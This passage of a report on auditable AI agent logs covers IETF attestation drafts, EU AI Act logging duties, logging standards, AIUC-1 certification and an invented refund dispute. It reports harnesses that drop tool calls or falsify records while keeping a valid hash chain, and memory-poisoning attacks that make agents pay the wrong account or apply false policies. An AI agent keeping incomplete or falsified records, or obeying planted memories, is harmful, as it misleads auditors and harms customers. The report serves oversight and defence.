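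Attestation provides evidence of which program produced the record. Birkholz and colleagues want to use the IETF's existing architecture for remote attestation, in which a computer gives a distant party signed evidence about its state. Typically, protected hardware hashes the recording program when the program starts and signs the hash with a key that the hardware's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier compares the hash with that of an approved version.

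At the refund shop, the hardware could release the record-signing key only to the approved recorder. A valid signature would then mean that the approved recorder had signed the record, not just that someone at the shop had used the key. An operator who modified the recorder to write "eligible" instead of "not eligible" would change its hash and lose access to the key. The altered version of aider in the Hearsay study would have failed this check.

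SWE-agent would have passed attestation despite leaving out the tool calls, because the unmodified程序 version left them out. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't establish that the program keeps complete records, so someone still has to test the approved version and test again after each update. It also can't establish that the recorder's inputs are true. The shop could connect an approved recorder to a fake order system that always returns "eligible", and the recorder would save the false answer.

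The format has a "recording-agent" field for the program that made the record. According to the July slides, this field is kept distinct from the agent in the conversation. But in the slides' example the recording program is Claude Code, which is also the harness, so naming the recorder separately doesn't make it independent. Attesting a second recorder between the harness and the model would give an auditor stronger evidence than attesting a harness that records its own activity.

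### Signing, storage and mandatory fields

Several other proposals overlap with this one, including Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, Emirdag's AI Agent Execution Profile, Toraman's action receipts and Stone's AIVS. For a company choosing a format, or a customer who may later rely on that company's records, the important differences are who signs, who holds the log and which protections are mandatory.

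In the Birkholz draft, the organization that runs the agent can also sign the record and hold the only full copy. The format is compatible with outside transparency services, but registering records with them is optional. A company could truthfully say that it uses the format while keeping every record on its own server.

Only three top-level fields are mandatory: the format version, the record's identifier and the session. The time of creation and the name of the recording program are optional. The February version requires logs to be protected against modification, but it only recommends the signed envelope and write-once storage. In IETF documents, implementers may depart from such a recommendation if they have a good reason. An auditor who receives a record in this format therefore has to find out whether it is signed, who signed it and whether anyone outside the shop registered it.

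The February version also recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which would cover a customer who complains after two months. But longer storage means holding more personal data. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that messages and tool results may contain such data, and say that retention has to be balanced against the need to keep as little of it as possible.

Linking records across services creates a privacy risk. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services connect one person's activities. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history can, including a medical condition or a job search that the person wants to hide from an employer. If the refund shop put a customer's permanent identifier in a public log, other businesses could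 match it with their own records. A new random identifier for each session would avoid this but would make it harder for an investigator to follow a customer's case across conversations.

### Where the proposal stands

In March 2026, Birkholz and colleagues took the draft to an IETF session in Shenzhen that helps new proposals find a suitable working group. They preferred a new group devoted to agent records, followed by the existing group for vCon, a standard container for recordings and transcripts of conversations. The IETF (2026) scheduled the session for 16 March, although the slides are dated November 2025.

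In July they presented it to the vCon group as a possible extension. The agent would appear as a party to the conversation, its visible messages as ordinary dialogue, and its tool calls and reasoning as an attached analysis. An organization could store a whole session as one analysis or each tool call as a separate one. The slides recommend separate analyses when someone may later need to remove or disclose only part of a record. If a session is signed as a whole, deleting one entry would invalidate the signature.

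The IETF's minutes show interest in the draft but no decision to adopt it. One participant, Jonathan Rosenberg, strongly supported the work but argued that vCon should represent reasoning and tool use for both human and AI agents, since humans also do these things, for instance when they fill in a customer form. He also suggested adding agent conversations to the group's official scope, but only after the group finished its current work. Another participant suggested replacing passwords and access keys in the logs with tracking identifiers. The group asked Birkholz and the vCon developer Thomas McCarthy-Howe to work with Rosenberg on fitting the two formats together.

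IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three other proposals that cite the draft. The vCon extension depends on it, while a protocol for witnessed execution and an architecture for auditing AI agents cite it as background.

The latest IETF meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, included a session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). This was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss whether a subject needs a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions, so the Birkholz draft was not up for adoption. The agenda covered use cases, the difference between logging and auditing, and a proposed charter, and it listed SCITT, vCon and remote attestation as related work. Even if the IETF approves such a charter, the new group will still have to choose a format and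 agree on its details before the format becomes a standard.

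## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the standards written for them

Using the record format proposed at the IETF is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes logging compulsory for some AI systems. It leaves most of the detail to technical standards, and the two that deal with logging were still in development in October 2026.

### Four duties

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organization that uses the system. The company whose language model runs inside the system is often a third party.

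Four provisions matter most for records. All of them cover only "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer for logs that the deployer controls.
- Article 15 requires appropriate cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

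Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for as long as suits the system's purpose, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), Article 12 requires logs that help detect risks and significant modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists mandatory log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, including agents, Article 12 does not specify whether a log must contain prompts, tool calls or retrieved memories.

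Article 15 protects the history an agent reads more than the record it leaves behind. Providers must address, where appropriate, attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. A forged tool result or a planted memory plausibly counts as such an input, so the provider of a high-risk agent would need some defence against attacks like the one on ElizaOS. But editing a record after the run does not change the system's outputs unless the agent later reloads that record. The duty of resilience also concerns unauthorized third parties, so it does not cover a company that rewrites its own log.

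### Which agents, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is high-risk. The loan agent in Arslan's experiment with Janus probably would be too, if it assessed individual borrowers. The refund agent and the ElizaOS trading bots are not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't include refunds or cryptocurrency trading, so the logging duties would not apply to them. Any requirement on their logs has to come from other laws, contracts or voluntary certification.

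A recruitment tool that only converts CVs to a common layout can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people, but its provider must document its assessment that the tool qualifies. If the refund shop started using its general-purpose agent to shortlist job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system. The agent's original maker would then have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the shop would have to build compliant logging without the maker's help.

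None of the four duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July and did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26.

| High-risk system | When the four duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
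| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

The exemption for existing systems could be large. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the logging duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Agents change often, though, and the amendment doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying model or adding a tool counts as a significant change.

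### No requirement for tamper evidence

Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, and neither do the two articles on retention. Companies that sell compliance and security products disagree on this point. Containment AI's *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026) tells customers that they must be able to prove nobody altered their logs. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) says the article contains nothing on protecting records from tampering. OriginStamp, a timestamping company, likewise argues that the Act requires logging but not tamper-proof logging. All three companies have an interest in selling protection.

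The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, comes closer because it requires covered products to protect stored data against changes the user has not authorized. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Such protection would help against an intruder but would not stop a company from editing its own log.

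The AI Act requires the system to be able to record events relevant to the three purposes, but it does not require a complete log. The provider initially decides which events are relevant. The Act also does not require anyone outside the provider to hold a copy. An authority can make a reasoned request for logs under the provider's control, but by then the provider may have held the only copy for months.

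BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for the standards based on a November 2022 draft of the Act, raised the possibility of sending logs to assessors in real time. European Commission observers suggested that this might not always be necessary and that a "blackbox" approach could work, in which data is stored and retrieved when needed. The comparison with an aircraft's black box is only partly apt, because the crew cannot easily rewrite a flight recorder.

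### Two standards with different jobs

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side of logging for AI systems in general, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the Act. The European standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. It also cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so a company claiming to follow prEN 18229-1 has to meet the parts of ISO/IEC 24970 that the European standard invokes.

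CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on from November 2025, leaves the choice of events largely to the provider. It requires providers to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which are relevant and which of those to log. Its list of triggers includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and human interventions. The provider must justify its criteria in the technical documentation and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log.

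According to VDE, the required contents include failed operations and retries. Such a rule would have covered most of the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records in the Hearsay study.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. For example, if a manager should have approved a rejection and never did, the missing approval can be an event. Logging such absences explicitly would make omissions easier to spot. The draft also requires the provider to keep logs when the harm in a hazardous situation is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

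The same draft defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Investigating a particular decision requires more information. A log could show that a recruitment agent matched the version on the market and was screening applications as intended, without containing the tool result that led it to reject someone.

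### What the drafts require on integrity

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The table groups the main provisions on reliable logs in the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 into these three categories.

| Provision | Force |
|---|---|
| The organization identifies its security and privacy requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality | Requirement |
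| Logs accurately represent the events selected | Requirement |
| Entries preserve data integrity over time | Recommendation |
| Entries follow the order of events, where technically feasible | Recommendation |
| Someone checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering | Possibility |

The first provision requires a company to decide what protection its logs need, but sets no minimum. The second requires the logs to be truthful. A harness that recorded "eligible" when the order system had returned "not eligible" would violate it, although an assessor who saw only the harness's log might never find out.

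The draft allows the logging component to be an external system, so it would permit a second writer or a transparency service. VDE reports that stored logs are subject to rules on who may read, write or delete entries, and that third parties must be able to guarantee secure storage and later deletion. These rules can block unauthorized access, but anyone with write permission could still change an entry.

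The European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than the absence of changes. It also has a separate clause on log protection, whose wording will matter more to providers than the ISO recommendations because the European standard, unlike ISO's, is designed to have legal effect.

Neither standard is likely to give auditors a common file format. The BSI proposal would have included machine-readable formats, but the ISO draft has only an example data structure in a non-binding annex. A provider could adopt a format such as the one proposed at the IETF or keep its own.

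### How a standard gains legal weight

Companies don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong reason to, because doing so makes it easier to show compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains that the Commission assesses whether a finished European standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets those requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

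The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard addresses. A logging standard can therefore give a provider this presumption for Article 12, but not for the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26(6). The Commission requested a separate standard for cybersecurity.

Neither logging standard can provide this benefit yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, lists the European version at the same stage. The other draft, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage, public enquiry, which opened on 28 May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reported that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published. All of them were originally due by April 2025.

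The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as the standard's publication date. If the drafters meet that date, the Commission will have about six months to assess it before the duties start for Annex III systems, and providers will have to adapt their logs in the same period.

The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own system. No outside body needs to check any of this before sale, because only biometric systems, among the uses listed in Annex III, can require an outside assessor. The 2026 amendment created a category for assessors that mentions "Agentic AI", but it does not extend outside assessment to agents in general.

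### A recruitment agent built from other companies' parts

A software company sells a recruitment agent to a private clinic. The agent calls a model from a second company, checks nursing licences through a third company's service and stores notes in a fourth company's memory database. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

A nurse applies for a job at a clinic. The AI agent ranking the applicants retrieves a note saying that her licence has expired, and ranks her last. The note is genuine, but it concerns another applicant with the same name. Five months later, she asks why the clinic rejected her.

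| Company | What it may hold | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The harness's record of messages, tool calls and results | Article 19, for logs it controls |
| Clinic | Exported logs, or the full record if it runs the agent itself | Article 26(6), for logs it controls |
| Model company | Copies of what the model read and wrote | None under Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Licence service | Its own log of queries and answers | None under Articles 19 and 26(6) |
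| Memory service | Stored notes and perhaps earlier versions | None under Articles 19 and 26(6) |

The hosting arrangement matters because of the phrase "under their control". If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the clinic may have only a dashboard, which can leave out important information, as dashboards did for the website chatbots. If the agent runs on the clinic's own servers, the software company may have no log at all, but the Act still requires the company to explain to the clinic, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

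The software company is best placed to reconstruct the run if the harness saved the full text of everything the model read. The ISO draft mentions communication between a system and its components, and the use of stored or external data, as possible sources of log information, but it doesn't require a copy of each retrieved memory. If the harness saved only the note's identifier and the memory service has since overwritten the note, it may be impossible to establish what the model read unless the model company still has a copy.

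Confirming what the harness recorded requires records from the other companies. The licence service's log might show that the agent never looked up this nurse, and the model company's copy could confirm that the note was in the context. But under a default retention period like OpenAI's 30 days, the model company may have deleted its copy by the time she complains.

The European Union's amendment gives the software company some leverage. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply, and a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. The agreement could oblige the model company to keep copies for six months, although the rule doesn't mention logs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt.

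The nurse can reconstruct very little herself. The Act gives her the right to have the clinic explain the agent's role in the decision, but no right to see the log. She may be able to get the personal data in the log under data protection law.

### How much to leave to providers

One argument for leaving the logging method open is that AI systems vary. A fixed list of fields written for a credit-scoring model would probably have no place for an agent's memories or for the moment it compacted its history. Recording everything would avoid that problem but would store far more personal data. The Commission also wants standards to be technology-neutral and based on performance, partly so that small companies can compete on equal terms. According to the ISO draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging can slow a system down.

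Mandating a particular technology could also create false confidence. For example, all the records that the modified harness falsified in the Hearsay study would have satisfied a law requiring hash chains.

The argument against so much freedom is that the provider chooses which events to record and how to protect the log, even though the log may later be evidence against it. A text file that the provider's staff can edit could satisfy Article 12 if it captured the relevant events. Article 19 would at least stop providers from deleting those logs within six months, which matters because few of the frameworks in the Hearsay study keep a lasting, unchanged record. But it does not require that edits be detectable. If the final standards are equally permissive, the presumption of conformity would make such logs harder to challenge.

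Flexibility is a good reason to leave open which events are logged, but a weaker reason to set no minimum for integrity. A standard could require that someone other than the log's owner be able to detect a changed or deleted entry, and still let providers choose between outside anchoring, a transparency service and copies held by customers. Anchoring a log is inexpensive, so cost is not a strong objection. In its request, the European Commission asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and this requirement would be one. Under the ISO draft's general requirement, an assessor can check whether a provider identified its own integrity needs, but has no minimum to judge them against.

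## AIUC-1 and other voluntary certification of agents

The AI Act's logging duties don't cover the refund shop's agent, but the shop can have the agent certified voluntarily. A certificate is a statement by someone other than the shop that it meets a requirement. How far others can rely on the certificate depends on what the assessor checked. The assessor may have checked only that a logging process exists, or also that nobody can change the logs unnoticed, or that the logs match what the agent did.

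### A standard from an insurer

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures them. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that the promise of agents is that they will do the work themselves, which makes the potential liability much bigger. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. One of them, E015, covers logs.

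ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the agents do when ElevenLabs' customers deploy them. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

The market around the standard is growing. The audit firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI offers its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* to companies that want to reassure large buyers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a registry of security assessments where certified companies can display an AIUC-1 mark.

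### What the logging requirement contains

myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces E015. Logging is mandatory, and the company has to show evidence every 12 months. The requirement has three parts:

| Part | What the company does | Status | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Records inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Core | Screenshot of logging code, settings or sample entries |
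| E015.2 | Sets retention periods and access controls, and removes sensitive data | Core | Screenshot of the storage system's settings |
| E015.3 | Makes logs tamper-evident and independently verifiable, so that gaps and reordering are detectable | Supplemental | Screenshot or documentation of write-once storage, hashing or similar |

Companies appear to choose which supplemental controls to adopt. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control that applies "where selected". The shop could therefore pass this version of E015 with a log that its own engineers can edit.

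AIUC may have tightened the rule since. AERF (2026), a project developing signed receipts for agent actions, describes a later numbering in which log integrity is E015.4, but does not specify whether that part is mandatory. A separate part for agents covers tool calls and their results, delegation between agents, and authorizations. In August, *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) quoted the developer Brian Kuan as saying that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging. Kuan sells in this market and AERF wants AIUC to recommend its format, so a buyer should check the version named on the certificate.

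AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and recommended keeping "auditable execution records" instead of relying on that reasoning. These would include inputs, retrieved content, tool calls with their results, permissions and human approvals. An investigator can check such records against outside sources, such as a payment service's list of refunds, but can rarely do the same with displayed reasoning.

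### How the audit works

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The process has four steps after the company has chosen which agents to certify:

1. AIUC collects policies and technical documents and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and other difficult cases.
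4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

The tests continue between annual audits. LatticeFlow's summary lists third-party tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, hallucinations, tool calls and customer-defined risks, but none for logs.

A refund example in AIUC's submission illustrates the difference. To guard against unauthorized refunds, a company provides its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This produces new evidence about the agent's behaviour, but the company still supplies the tool-call records.

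A tester could also use the same tests to check whether the log is complete. It knows every message it sent and every reply it received, so it could search the log for each one. This would take little extra work, but it would miss events the tester never sees, such as the rejected tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records.

A screenshot is much weaker evidence because it can show that write-once storage is switched on, but not that the harness sends every event there. In the Hearsay study, a screenshot of the modified harness's hash chain could have looked valid.

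### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The company under audit also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business.

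AIUC's founders respond that AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies, which gives it a reason to be strict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that requiring developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance would give insurers a financial stake in risk assessments.

This argument is stronger for an agent's behaviour than for its log. An insurer loses money when an agent makes an expensive mistake, so it has good reason to test for mistakes. But if a customer cannot prove that the mistake happened, the insurer may not have to pay. The insurer's interest in a tamper-evident log therefore doesn't always match the customer's, although it does want a reliable record when it doubts its own policyholder's account.

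Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to include. A shop might certify the agent that talks to customers and leave out a second one that sends money. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what the audit covered and to request evidence from the latest quarterly tests.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

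Buyers often ask for two older kinds of assurance. SOC 2 is an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls, prepared under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Neither was designed to examine individual agents.

SOC 2 Type II is the more demanding form of SOC 2. The auditor tests whether controls worked over six to twelve months, according to Fini, a company that sells customer-service agents. This is better evidence than a screenshot taken on one day. But SOC 2's criteria are general and don't prescribe tamper-evident agent logs, and companies largely choose which controls they use to meet them. An auditor can test write-once storage if a company relies on it as a control, but may test only access restrictions if the company relies on those instead.

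SOC 2 also has an optional category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An auditor could use it to check whether approved refunds reach the right customers, but that wouldn't show that the harness had recorded every tool call or attributed each message to the right party.

Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to determine at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. It does not specify how to protect the logs. An organization can also exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion, so a buyer needs to see the list of controls that the certificate covers.

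ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 separate the roles that AIUC combines. Zeltser notes that accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and that the accountants' institute governs SOC 2. Both schemes are more independent than AIUC-1 but cover agents in less detail. That detail matters for logs, because an independent auditor who checks only that logging is switched on will not find a false tool result.

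### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls used mainly by government agencies. Control AU-9 protects audit records from unauthorized changes, and stricter versions require storing the records on a separate system or protecting them cryptographically. AU-10 requires evidence that prevents someone from falsely denying that they took an action. These controls could apply to an agent's log, but they don't address questions specific to agents, such as whether the log must include the memories a model read.

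NIST plans to adapt the catalogue through overlays, which explain how to apply its controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. (The name changed after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Both overlays are still proposals, and the page has no draft of either. The outline that NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI, not agents.

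OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, gives more specific advice in *Agentic AI* (2025), which describes 17 threats. One is memory poisoning, the type of attack that worked on ElizaOS. In one scenario, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in memory shared by several customer-service agents, which then apply the wrong policy. In another, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent treats chartered flights as free.

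OWASP recommends keeping users' sessions separate, recording the source of each memory and checking new memories before saving them. It also recommends taking snapshots so that operators can restore an earlier state. If an agent makes payments, restoring a snapshot could duplicate them, as seen with restored checkpoints.

Another of the 17 threats is "repudiation and untraceability", meaning that nobody can trace an action to whoever was responsible. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker exploits weak logging so that unauthorized payments are only partly recorded or not recorded at all. OWASP recommends comprehensive, signed and immutable logs, but signing would not reveal payments that were never recorded.

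Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reproduces OWASP's shorter list of threats to agents, which has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning but not for untraceability. A company that used only this list could easily give more attention to the history its agent reads than to the record of what the agent does.

### A log for the customer to check

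Kuan's halo-record, by contrast, gives customers a log they can test themselves. It is an open-source Python package that runs inside an agent and records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a secret key or the vendor's permission.

As with any hash chain, a vendor that holds the only copy can change or delete entries and rebuild the chain so that it still passes verification.

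Kuan proposes an outside witness that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest digest. Suppose the shop's agent comes from a software vendor, and the witness records 200 entries on Monday and 240 on Tuesday. If the vendor later deletes Tuesday's 40 entries and rebuilds the chain, the log will not match the witness's digest for entry 240. As with other anchoring, entries added since the witness last stored a digest can still be changed without detection. The witness also cannot count actions that bypass the recorder.

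Kuan has a commercial interest in this arrangement because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. An outside witness is still needed, but a customer could store the two values without buying the service. Kuan says vendors adopt the tool because "it closes deals", but also that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### What an auditor's sample can miss

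Even when no law requires it, large customers can push companies to keep better logs by refusing to sign contracts, and insurers can do so by refusing cover or charging more. These decisions depend on what auditors find, but auditors rarely read a whole log. In July, an autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took about 17,600 actions in five days. Zorz calculates that reading them at one a minute would take twelve days without a break.

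Auditors therefore take samples, and it matters where the samples come from. In the GPT-5.5 runs of the Hearsay study, 37 of SWE-agent's 412 tool calls were missing from its records. An auditor who picked 25 calls from those records and checked them would never pick a missing one, however large the sample. If the auditor instead picked 25 calls at random from the outside log and looked for them in SWE-agent's records, the chance of finding at least one gap would be:

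```
1 - (375/412)^25 = about 90%
```

The refund shop's auditor could check whether each refund on the payment service's list appears in the agent's log. This would reveal unrecorded refunds without requiring a new kind of log. It wouldn't reveal attempts that never reached the payment service, so a record from a second writer would still be useful.

The table compares what each scheme provides for an agent's record. The AIUC-1 entry uses the version of E015 in which tamper evidence is supplemental.

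| Scheme | Integrity | Authenticity | Completeness | Freshness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (E015) | Optional | No specific check | Optional check for gaps in the stored log | No specific check | No comparison with outside records |
| SOC 2 | Depends on the company's controls | Depends on the company's controls | Depends on the company's controls | Depends on the company's controls | No specific check of agent logs |
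| ISO/IEC 42001 (A.6.2.8) | Method left open | No specific check | Logging on while the system is in use | No specific check | No specific check |
| NIST SP 800-53 | AU-9 | AU-10, where selected | Organization chooses which events to log | No agent-specific control | No agent-specific control |
| OWASP guidance | Recommends immutable logs | Recommends signed logs and sources for memories | Recommends comprehensive logging | No specific check for replay | Recommends fact-checking memories, not logs |
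| halo-record with an outside witness | Up to the witness's last visit | Hash chain alone doesn't prove authorship | Reveals later deletions, not unrecorded actions | Up to the witness's last visit | No |

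## Who is liable when the history was wrong

Auditors and insurers can push a company to keep better records, but someone who has already lost money may need a court to order repayment. The court then has to decide whether to believe the operator's log and which of several companies has to pay. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so the dispute in this section is invented.

### An invented dispute over $4,000

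An online shop owes a customer $4,000 for furniture she returned. The shop's agent pays refunds by bank transfer and looks up each customer's account number in notes that another company stores. An attacker has replaced the number in her note, so the agent sends the money to an account the attacker opened in her name with stolen documents. By the time she complains, two months later, the attacker has emptied the account.

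The dispute involves six parties:

- The customer says she never gave the shop that account number.
- The shop is the operator.
- The developer built the agent and its harness, and sells them to many shops.
- The memory host stores the agent's notes.
- The model provider runs the model that read the note and requested the payment.
- The attacker has disappeared.

The shop's log contains these entries:

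```
10:02:11   memory retrieved     note 88
10:02:14   payment requested    $4,000 to account on file
10:02:15   payment confirmed    $4,000
10:02:17   sent to customer     "Your refund is on its way."
```

Nobody has tampered with this log, and every event in it took place, but the harness saved only the note's number. The log therefore shows neither the text the model read nor who wrote it. The memory host keeps only the latest version of each note. It deletes its access records after 30 days, and the model provider deletes its copies of the model's input after the same period. Attacks on ElizaOS and similar agents showed that an attacker can plant a false memory in several ways, and no surviving record indicates which one this attacker used.

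The shop says that it paid the account on file, that the account was in the customer's name, and that she must have the money.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The best-known case of courts trusting faulty computer records involves Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence.

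In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

A change in the law had made the prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after which courts presumed that computers work correctly and that evidence from software is accurate, unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*). The subpostmasters had to find that contrary evidence in a system the Post Office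 and Fujitsu controlled.

The presumption is still in place. The government asked for expert views on it in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, proposed bringing section 69 back, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March she proposed a different test, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard shows that she withdrew it after the government offered to deal with the problem through court rules. Another peer, Lord Arbuthnot, relayed the minister's account of stricter systems abroad, such as France's, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

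The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, approved draft changes in May and sent them to ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), lists no change on computer evidence.

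The presumption would hurt the customer most if the shop accused her of fraud, claiming she had collected the refund and then denied receiving it. She would have to cast doubt on systems that belong to the shop and its suppliers. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate, according to Hansard, how a person in this position could make a case without proper access to the system.

Proof that the computers worked would not resolve the case, however, because none of them malfunctioned. The memory host returned the note it had stored, and the agent paid the account in the note. The question is whether the account number came from the customer. In English criminal cases, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 already lets prosecutors use a machine's statement as evidence of a fact only if they prove that any information it depends on from a person was accurate. The draft rules from May aim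 to improve compliance with this section, so they might help her more than a return to section 69 would.

The outcome is less clear if she sues the shop for her money in an English civil court. Mayer Brown writes that no presumption was ever introduced for civil cases. But the Bentham's Gaze briefing note *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes the presumption as one that courts apply in general and as relevant to payment disputes. Even without a formal presumption, a judge may well trust an ordinary business system until someone gives a reason not to.

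### Authenticating a log in a US court

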